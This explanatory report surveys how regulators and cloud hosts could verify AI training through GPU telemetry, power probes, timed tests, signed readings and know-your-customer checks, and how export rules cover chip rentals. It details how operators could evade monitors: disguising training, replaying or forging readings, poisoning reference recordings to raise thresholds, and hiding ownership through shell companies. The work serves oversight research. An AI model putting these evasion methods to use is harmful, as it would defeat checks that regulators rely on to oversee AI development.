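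How much this improves precision depends on why the classifier makes mistakes. If its errors are independent, it will rarely misclassify an innocent job three times in a row. But some innocent jobs may look like training throughout. The table compares independent errors with a case in which the classifier flags the same 1% of innocent jobs every time, while the overall false-positive rate remains 3.06%. Both cases again assume that one job in 1,000 is forbidden.

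| Flags required in a row | Precision if every error is independent | Precision if 1% of innocent jobs always look like training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 97% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, precision never rises much above 9%, however long the host watches. Persistent false alarms outnumber real cases by ten to one, and taking more readings of the same jobs does not remove them.

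Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that many errors are of this persistent kind. Their classifier was 98.15% accurate with five-second windows and 98.2% to 99.0% accurate with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. If random noise had caused most of the errors, averaging over longer windows should have removed more of them. In an extreme case from Kimpson's test, one classifier got all 170 windows from the prompt-reading run wrong.

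Longer observation can still help. In simulations of a whole data centre's power draw, the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day their detector caught at least 87% of such runs. If detection had been independent across the day's 288 five-minute periods, hardly any runs would have escaped, so the escape of up to 13% suggests that some runs were consistently hard to detect.

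Kimpson's own monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows look wrong. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The half hour of real work produced no false alarms, which is still consistent with a true rate as high as six an hour.

An independent second check with the same error rates would raise precision in the first example from 3% to 51%. Power readings from outside the GPU might provide such a check. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with the whole machine's power draw at the wall socket. The rest of the machine drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under some of the disguises, which kept the main processor busy.

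### Conditions the study didn't test

The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because they involve so much communication, and their results on several GPUs support that. But the hardware connecting separate machines differs from the links inside a single machine, and nobody has published a comparable test at frontier scale. Kimpson and colleagues' data-centre results come entirely from simulated power readings.

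All the chips were NVIDIA models released since 2020. In the Alibaba cluster, at least 59% of the chips come from other makers. Other chips report similar quantities, but a host would need new recordings to find out whether they show the same patterns.

The innocent work was also less varied than what real data centres run. Rahman and Tajdari mention several gaps, including servers that answer many users at once. That omission is serious because online inference was the most common type of job at Alibaba, making up 54.6% of the total. Those jobs typically used only 6% of the GPU's computing units. The error rate on such work could be higher or lower than 3.06%, and the number of false alarms in practice would depend heavily on that rate.

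The runs were also short, averaging under three minutes, so the study can't show how the classifier's mistakes would accumulate over a five-hour job. Finally, all the results assume that the readings are genuine, which can't be taken for granted when the suspect operates the machines.

### Reinforcement learning

Some training consists largely of inference. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many answers to a set of problems, software scores the answers, and a training step adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Only the training step involves a backward pass. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, and it can take much of the computing.

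Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement-learning runs, so their accuracy figures don't directly apply to reinforcement learning. How easily a host could detect it probably depends on how the developer schedules the work. Suppose the same GPUs repeatedly generate answers for eight minutes and then train for two. A perfect classifier would label about 80% of the windows as inference. A host that flagged a job only if most of its windows looked like training would miss this one, while a host that flagged a job for any such window would also flag nearly every innocent job lasting an hour. To detect this kind of job, a host would have to look for short bursts of training that recur at regular intervals, and nobody has yet measured how often innocent work produces the same pattern.

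Developers can also generate answers and train the model on separate GPUs. The GPUs that generate answers then only run the model, so their readings should resemble those from other large batches of text generation. Such batches are common in lawful work. At Alibaba, offline inference, which includes generating data and testing models, made up 21.6% of jobs. The host would see a training job beside a possibly much larger inference job. It would need other evidence, such as a record of updated weights passing between them, to show that the two were one project.

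A host applying a threshold could greatly underestimate a training run's total if it counted only the operations on GPUs that appeared to be training. A rule would have to specify whether the computing used to write answers counts towards that total.

### What more detailed readings can add

Chips can also report much finer detail than these nine readings. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses performance counters, which tally the operations and memory transfers in each small program that a GPU runs. It collects them with a profiling tool that NVIDIA designed for debugging. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes.

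The two systems test different things, so their accuracy figures aren't comparable. According to sept-usc's own project page, *Wave*, its system checks whether a model is at least, or at most, a claimed size. A customer could use the minimum-size check to find out whether a cloud service was secretly running a smaller model than promised. The researchers tested this check on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using claims that a model was at least 75% of its true size, which the system should accept, and at least 125%, which it should reject.

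The slowdown would make continuous monitoring impractical, but it matters less for spot checks. The minimum-size test needs data from generating only two tokens, so a host could profile a tiny part of a job and run the rest at full speed. A size check would also complement a training classifier if a rule exempted small models.

### Training is not the same as misuse

The question "is this GPU training a model?" is relevant to only some rules, although Rahman and Tajdari describe it as the question relevant to governance. If developers must declare every large training run, whatever its purpose, a host can show a breach by establishing that a workload was training, that it was large enough to require declaration and that nobody declared it. GPU readings help establish the first, and billing records the second.

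Even then, an alarm is only a reason to investigate. Kimpson's monitor learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. Its alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded each weight update, so the model never changed. Kimpson compares these alarms to anomalies under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate even though the explanation may be innocent.

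Telling dangerous training from harmless training is harder because, as Shavit pointed out, the two may differ only in their code and data. A job that trains a model on papers about making viruses more infectious goes through the same forward passes, backward passes and weight updates as one that trains it on medieval poetry. None of the studies described here offers a way to tell such jobs apart using GPU readings.

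For inference, the classifier can at best show that no training took place. Most people who misuse AI ask a finished model for help and don't train anything. The GPU does the same kind of work whether the model is writing a phishing email or a party invitation.

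## Whether the readings can be trusted when the operator is the suspect

A GPU classifier can only be as accurate as the readings it receives, which usually come from software. If the suspected party controls that software, it can make it report any numbers. How much this matters depends on who is monitoring whom.

A cloud host can be fairly confident in its readings of a tenant's activity because it owns the machines and the building. It can take readings from its own management hardware or from the power supply, neither of which the tenant can physically reach. The main exception is a tenant who rents a whole machine, including the operating system, because some GPU readings may then come from software the tenant controls.

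A regulator watching a company that runs its own data centre is much worse off, because the company controls the software on the chips, the network that carries the reports and access to the building. Gargiulo and Kulp point out two ways to cheat. The company can forge readings by reporting numbers it never measured, or replay them by recording the readings from a permitted job and sending them again while a forbidden job runs. A better classifier doesn't help against a replay, because it would correctly identify the recording as permitted work.

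Because the operator could falsify the readings, researchers have tried measuring from outside the chip, comparing the readings with what the operator has declared, giving the chip timed tests, and having the hardware sign its own reports.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The inspector would own the probe, so the operator could change its readings only by changing what the GPU does. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen, compared with 55% for labelling everything as training. Accuracy was still about 95% with roughly 38,000 readings a second instead of ten million, so inspectors could probably use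 much simpler equipment.

Another 680 recordings showed training that the operator had disguised in one of four ways. In the first three, the operator split the weight update into small pieces, slowed the chip down, or mixed real training steps with decoy inference. The fourth used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA's updates are brief, and after the operator diluted them with decoy inference, they took up only about 1% of each recording.

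Gargiulo and Kulp tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for every disguise except diluted LoRA, where it caught 48% to 88%. Adding a rule that detects the short, deep dip in current during a weight update raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98%.

The 98% is less reassuring than it looks because they designed the rule for a disguise they had already seen. An operator who knew about the rule would try to fill in the dip, which they didn't test. They chose a threshold that added no false alarms on the recordings they used to set it, but it did add some on recordings they had held back. The stronger deterrent may be the 28% to 69% loss of training speed mentioned earlier.

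It's also unclear how well such a classifier works outside the lab that built it. Kimpson found that the version trained on disguises raised false alarms on prompt reading, which is surprising because its training examples of inference were also prompt reading. Both studies used the same type of GPU, but their recording equipment and methods differed.

Putting a probe on every GPU would require a great deal of equipment and, Gargiulo and Kulp expect, inspectors continuously on site. One meter on the building's power supply would be far easier to install and guard. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a meter detected the regular cycle of an undisguised large training run in at least 96% of five-minute periods, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed only two readings a second. The most effective way to hide the cycle was to vary the amount of work between weight updates. This didn't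 slow the chips, but it made the model learn less from each piece of text. In a test on a very small model, reaching the same result this way required 93% more computing.

The meter responds to a regular cycle, however, so any other job with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

### How much computing a power meter can miss

An inspector might instead use the meter to check whether the electricity used matches the total work the operator declares. This is difficult because the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured a range of 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules on an NVIDIA A100, depending mostly on the number format.

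Even if the inspector knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, its cost can vary from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. A dishonest operator can do the declared work cheaply, let the inspector assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit operations at about 0.51 picojoules each. The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over. Kimpson and colleagues therefore take the smaller of two limits:

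hidden work = min(energy left unexplained / energy per hidden operation, time left over × speed of hidden work)

Hidden work is measured as a fraction of what the machine could do if it ran 16-bit work the whole time. The worst case comes when the declared work fills 42% of the machine's time. The other 58% is available for 8-bit work, which runs twice as fast, so up to 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the machine's 16-bit capacity could go unnoticed. This upper bound assumes that every condition favors the operator at once. One constructed schedule hid 0.41 times that capacity.

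The bound falls to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions considered, which include letting the inspector re-run the declared work. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, that is still the full output of 5,900 GPUs. This might be tolerable under a rule aimed at the largest training runs, but it's too much for a rule meant to catch smaller ones.

### Comparing the readings with a declaration

Re-running declared work helps because the inspector no longer has to interpret the readings from scratch. Kimpson's monitor extends this idea by learning only from recordings that inspectors make of the declared work and flagging anything unlike it. It therefore needs no examples of training, and an operator hiding training has to make it look like the particular work declared, not just like some kind of inference.

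The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. A model fitted only to this work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows in which training was hidden, across five disguises. Kimpson also ran the model continuously over a day in which training was hidden between stretches of inference. It detected all 188 usable episodes of training, typically within three seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds.

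These results come from one small model, and the operator didn't adapt to the detector. The five disguises also did not include diluted LoRA, which gave earlier classifiers the most trouble. The scores were also close. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68 on the detector's scale, while the best-hidden training run scored as low as 0.66.

A company serving dozens of models would also have much more to declare. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all prompt reading. Recordings from a few minutes of one day were not enough either, because a detector based on them flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

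### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson distinguishes two ways for a monitor to fail. One is a loud failure, in which the monitor raises alarms during permitted work. In one test, the inspectors' reference didn't include an idle GPU, so the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. This made the monitor useless, but anyone could see that something was wrong.

A monitor that fails silently misses forbidden work and raises no alarms, so it appears to be working perfectly. Kimpson produced such a failure with a small mistake. The monitor uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set the threshold for how unusual a reading must be to count. Idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second. The idle recordings scored as so unusual that the threshold rose to accommodate them, and the monitor then missed all 188 episodes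 of forbidden work.

An operator could cause the same failure on purpose. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of reference recordings used to set the threshold hid one of the training runs completely. Inspectors therefore have to watch the reference recordings being made and be sure that nothing else is running on the chip at the time.

One safeguard is to run some training deliberately and see whether the monitor flags it. This exposed the monitor with the missing idle time, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But it wouldn't have exposed the sabotaged monitor, which missed the hidden run but still flagged over 99% of ordinary training. The test therefore has to resemble the kind of cheating that inspectors are worried about.

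Any kind of telemetry can fail obviously, as when a sensor stops reporting, or silently. Replayed readings are among the hardest failures to notice because the inspector keeps receiving normal-looking numbers. Months without an alarm are therefore poor evidence of compliance unless the inspector has also tested the system with realistic violations.

### False alarms across a whole data centre

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is a good result for one GPU. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. If each took an inspector ten minutes, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times. The rate on busy GPUs could be much higher, since the GPU was idle for most of those 8.8 hours.

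Pooling the alarms would help a lot, because a large training run uses many GPUs at once. At Kimpson's false-alarm rate, a group of 1,000 GPUs would average about two false alarms a minute, whereas a training run across the whole group should set off alarms on nearly all of them. Inspectors could ignore any minute with fewer than 20 alarms. If the errors were independent, false alarms would almost never reach that number.

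But the errors would often not be independent. A software update or a new type of request could change the readings on every GPU in the group at once. Inspectors would still need an easy way to follow up, such as automatically requesting the job's log and re-running a short part of the job on a computer they trust. A rule that ignores small numbers of alarms would also miss small training runs, though these matter less if the agreement covers only very large ones.

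### Setting the GPU a timed test

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, start from the assumption that neither the GPU nor the computer it sits in can be trusted. Instead of asking the GPU for readings, the inspector sets it a task and measures how long it takes. Their most practical test checks whether the GPU's own memory is free:

1. The inspector fills 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory with random data, which can't be compressed.
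2. At an unpredictable moment, the inspector sends a fresh random number.
3. The GPU has to combine that number with data scattered across the 60 gigabytes and return the result.
4. The inspector checks both the answer and the delay.

If the operator has moved the random data elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which was easy to detect. The operator can't replay an old answer, because the fresh number would make it wrong.

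The test could support a claim that a GPU is idle or in reserve. It reveals little about a GPU that is supposed to be busy, and nothing about what any job is for. A small model could also run in the memory the test leaves free. The GPU can't serve a large model while the test is in place, so an inspector couldn't use the test on working machines all the time.

Monfared and colleagues also tried tasks that compete with other work for the processor, including large matrix multiplications and long chains of calculations. The tasks took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU. However, they have to run continuously, which uses more power, and some noticeably slowed the model.

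For a regulator, the most serious weakness is that an operator could run the test on a different GPU from the one being checked. Monfared and colleagues propose a numerical fingerprint that would identify the type of GPU, but it can't distinguish between two of the same type. They consider this acceptable, but a data-centre operator may own thousands of identical chips and could keep a few free to run the tests. Testing every declared GPU at once would make this harder, though the operator could still use undeclared chips. Monfared and colleagues also leave thresholds and error rates to future work, so nobody yet knows how many honest operators would fail.

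### Readings signed by the chip

A more direct solution is for the chip to sign its own readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. Each chip would create a pair of cryptographic keys, keep the private key in a protected component and give the public key to the regulator. A meter inside the chip would count a quantity such as clock cycles or arithmetic operations. The chip would sign the count with its private key, and the regulator would use the public key to confirm which chip had signed it and that nobody had altered it since.

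A signature alone doesn't stop an operator from resending last week's report, because its signature is still valid. Rahman and Tajdari suggest tying each report to a number that's used only once. For their classifier of ordinary GPU readings to be trusted, the monitoring program would also have to get its readings by a route the operator can't interfere with, and the hardware would have to confirm that the operator hasn't replaced the program with one that labels everything as inference.

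Even then, the signature authenticates only the message. If someone has tampered with the meter, the chip will sign a false count. An operator could also leave some chips out of its reports, so the regulator needs to know which chips took part in a job.

Most chip security is designed to protect the owner from outsiders, but here the owner is the potential attacker. O'Gara and colleagues note that the equipment for examining and altering finished chips is getting cheaper. A sealed enclosure could defend against tampering by erasing the chip's keys if anyone opens it. A more drastic option is a thin layer of nanothermite, a reactive powder that would burn out the chip. Any such enclosure has to let out the heat of a chip drawing hundreds of watts. False triggers must also be extremely rare, since even a low rate would disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips.

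This is still a proposal. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that neither the tamper-resistant route for readings nor the verified monitoring software existed yet.

### What confidential computing hides and proves

Confidential computing is the closest thing to this that companies can already use. It runs a job inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed-off part of a processor described earlier, so that a cloud host can run a customer's software without seeing the customer's data, including prompts, outputs and weights. The host may also lose some readings. Kimpson and colleagues cite several studies in which a GPU's internal counters revealed details of the model it was running, so designers trying to hide the customer's work have good reason to withhold those counters. The host still has its billing records, the power draw at the cable and the sizes of the packets going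 in and out.

Before a job starts, the same hardware can also sign a hash of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The customer can use the signed hash to check that the host hasn't altered the software, and the host or a regulator can use it to check that the customer is running an approved program. A provider that can't read the prompts could therefore still require a particular monitoring program inside the sealed environment.

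Attestation identifies the program, but not necessarily what the program does with data it receives later. If the approved software can run any script, the signature reveals very little about the job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger version called a workload certificate. The chip would sign a statement that a model came from particular code and data, or that an output came from a particular model. Developers have released a limited open-source version. A full version would also have to stop operators from omitting the certificate for a forbidden job, and recognise deliberately disguised weights and data.

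Security weaknesses in today's chips are a bigger problem for regulators than for cloud hosts. According to Monfared and colleagues, NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its confidential computing is meant to withstand, and researchers have already broken it at low cost. A company under investigation can attach equipment to the memory of machines in its own building, which a remote cloud tenant can't do.

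Baker and colleagues also doubt the present generation. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Current systems can still be useful when the parties broadly trust one another. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software non-profit, to run safety tests without either side revealing its secrets.

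### Six layers of verification

Because each technical method has serious gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend using several that fail in different ways. Their proposal concerns agreements between rival states about projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
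|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Current chips are probably hackable and may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware, and the data must be readable |
| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate total computing, while trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Estimates are imprecise, and small margins of error may need a sensor on every chip |
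| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies gather evidence with or without the operator's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Work by Gargiulo and Kulp, and separately by Kimpson, belongs to the third layer. It has made the sensors more credible since Baker and colleagues wrote, but only on single GPUs. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around all three technical layers until much more research and testing has been done.

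The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, because they need no new technology. They also help catch replayed GPU readings, which are hard to detect from telemetry. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, and an operator that replays its readings has to trust everyone who knows about it to keep quiet.

None of the sensors helps if the forbidden training takes place in a building the inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, using inspections, video cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. This would be easiest for chips that haven't been made yet. For those already sold, inspectors would have to work out where they are and who owns them.

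## Whether cloud providers can establish who is renting the computing power

Signed readings can show what a chip did, but not which customer it did it for. Cloud providers identify their customers through identity documents, payment details and company registers, and the customers supply much of this information themselves. Since 19 November 2026, whether a data centre's chips need an American licence can depend on where its customers' parent companies have their headquarters.

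### What the checks involve

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks for computing power use four steps from banking. For example, a company registered in Singapore might want to rent 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips from a data centre in Malaysia.

1. The provider establishes the customer's identity. It asks for the company's registration papers and a director's passport, and checks them against official records.
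2. It looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. If the shares belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, it asks who owns that.
3. It monitors the account for changes, such as a new shareholder, payments from an unrelated firm or log-ins from an unexpected country.
4. It reports to the authorities what the law requires.

If the customer's answers are all true, the provider knows who pays and who controls the customer. It still doesn't know what the chips are for, because the customer would submit the same documents whether it was training a translation model or a model for designing weapons. It also may not know who is using the chips, since the customer may rent them to someone else.

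The definition of an owner also matters. US banks have had to identify anyone who holds at least 25% of a company, plus one person who manages it. If five partners own 20% each, the bank has to identify only the manager.

### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute providers to carry out know-your-customer checks. Working closely with industry, the government would set a threshold of computing power that captures the development of high-risk frontier models, tell providers what records to keep and which customers to report, build up the staff and expertise to run and enforce the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt something similar.

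The threshold is the main difference from banking, where even a small account requires an identity check. Egan and Heim want to exempt developers who aren't working on frontier AI, so most customers would fall outside the scheme. They call the threshold "dynamic" because it would have to change over time. Frontier models have used more computing with each generation, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover ordinary companies. But developers also learn to build equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason not to raise the threshold too quickly.

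The other tasks address things a provider can't do alone. A provider may be unable to tell that a customer is a front for a foreign military, but a government may have intelligence about it. And if only American providers run checks, a customer they reject can rent from a provider abroad.

Egan and Heim consider the scheme more precise and flexible than existing proposals for controlling frontier development, though they accept that it wouldn't address every AI risk. It is flexible partly because a provider can cut off a rental when it discovers a problem, whereas a shipped chip is hard to get back.

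*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models, says that cloud providers could use their billing records to report each customer's computing use. It also suggests a direct line between providers and law enforcement so that police could alert a provider to a suspicious customer.

### From the 2024 proposal to export controls

The first American attempt at such a scheme grew out of two executive orders. In January 2021, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. In October 2023, President Biden added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity.

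In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined the identity checks with the reports on AI training, which CDT and the Global Network Initiative criticised. The rule would also have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to check their customers. The department took comments until 29 April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but the 2021 order still provided one for the identity checks.

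More recent rules rely on export controls, which restrict where American technology can go. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China, including that the final recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also give the government a list of intended remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in China, Russia and several other countries.

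The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The Commerce Department later acted without waiting for a new law.

### The rule of November 2026

For years, American export controls covered the sale of a chip but not the rental of its computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore lawfully rent one in another country.

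The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that gap. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if all of the following are true:

- The chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies, directly or indirectly.
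- Those companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.
- The person making the transaction has "knowledge" of this.

The data centre can be anywhere in the world. The government decides licence applications case by case.

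US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. A data centre whose customer is a new company with no staff, a Chinese director and a budget of $50 million can't protect itself by not asking who owns the company. But a supplier that investigates properly and is deceived by a good forgery may not have broken this part of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed places.

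The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. A centre that bought chips to serve Indonesian banks, then started renting a significant share of them to a Chinese developer, would need a licence for the change. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the government sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

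The whole rule took effect on publication, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment on it.

### What the threshold means in chips

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP comes from the chip controls of October 2023, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

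TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

The 2 is there because each step consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. At its theoretical top speed, an H100 performs about 495 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast and each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips.

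| NVIDIA chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 333 |

This threshold is much lower than the 10²⁶ operations in the revoked 2023 order. With 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and reaching 10²⁶ at that speed would take more than four years. TPP also measures how much computing is available at one time, whereas the earlier threshold measured the total used in a training run. A company with access to 800 H100s for a week would therefore be above the new threshold, while one with 700 for three years would be below it, although it could do more than 130 times as much computing.

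The two main tests are counting the chips a provider has made available and asking the customer about ownership. A provider can apply both without seeing any prompts, code or weights, but a customer can fake the ownership answer more easily than the chip count.

One exemption doesn't fit this pattern, because applying it requires knowing what the chips are doing. The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s for recommendations and use half of them to train a language model, and the provider couldn't detect the change from the retailer's ownership papers or the number of chips. It would have to rely on the customer's word or on the GPU readings discussed earlier. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was built to separate training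 from other work, not to identify which kind of model is being trained.

### How a customer can hide its owner

A customer can get around a provider's ownership check with a false passport, or with genuine papers for a company that exists mainly to conceal somebody else.

*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) provides the best evidence on how easily people can obtain anonymous shell companies. The researchers posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should verify their clients' identities. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. Telling firms about the rules didn't improve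 compliance, and offering to pay extra for confidentiality made it worse.

The experiment is old, and some countries have since tightened their rules, but a cloud provider still has to check a foreign customer's ownership against records that others collected. The owners of American companies can also be hard to identify. In March 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted companies formed in the United States from a new requirement to report their owners to a federal database.

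A subsidiary's ownership is easier to establish if the owner doesn't hide it. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary appears in the parent's accounts, and the headquarters test is meant to cover it. Even so, the US government has applied ownership rules unevenly. In 2023 it introduced a licence requirement for chip sales to overseas companies with a Chinese parent, but in 2025 it cast doubt on that requirement by announcing that it wouldn't enforce a later set of chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified a year later, in May 2026, that these sales needed a licence. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it was unclear how many chips had been exported in that year.

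A related rule, which extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). While it is on hold, this rule doesn't apply even if a provider discovers that a blacklisted firm owns its customer.

Some arrangements fall outside the headquarters test. A Chinese investor with 30% of a Singapore company is not normally its parent. A founder can move a company's headquarters abroad and keep most of the engineers in China. Due diligence might uncover these connections, but the provider would then have to decide whether they changed the customer's legal status. Nominee shareholders, who hold shares for someone else, make ownership even harder to trace because the register names them instead of the real owner.

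### What the diversion of chips shows

Customers have deceived sellers of AI hardware about where it was going. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would end up with servers worth about $390 million. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that concealed the real recipients.

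The largest suspected case is unresolved. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, passed NVIDIA chips to China, according to Stan. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If the suspicions are right, even a very large NVIDIA customer could obscure where its chips went.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, enough to fill more than 180 clusters of 760 chips each.

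These cases mostly involve sales, and a company that rents out chips is better placed to identify its customers than one that sells them. A seller may never see the chip or the buyer again, while a cloud provider keeps the hardware, receives monthly payments and can see the IP addresses from which people log in. If a supposed Indonesian start-up always logs in from Shanghai and an unrelated Hong Kong firm pays its bills, the provider has reason to ask questions. The customer can hide its location behind a relay in Jakarta and pay through an Indonesian bank, but it has to keep this up for as long as it rents the chips.

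Resellers weaken this advantage. If a data centre leases 5,000 chips to a local cloud company, which rents them to 40 customers, the data centre's operator sees only one tenant. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator is supposed to ask about the 40 customers. The local company has that information, but it also has a financial interest in keeping those customers.

Suppliers are also imposing their own conditions, but these can track revenue instead of the amount of computing power rented. NVIDIA has reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider with 10,000 H100s could meet that condition while earning 49% of its revenue from Chinese companies and renting them about 4,900 chips, more than six times the threshold in the rule.

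### What banks have achieved

Banks have run know-your-customer checks for decades, so their experience gives some idea of what to expect if cloud providers do the same. Banks file many reports, but investigators follow up few of them individually.

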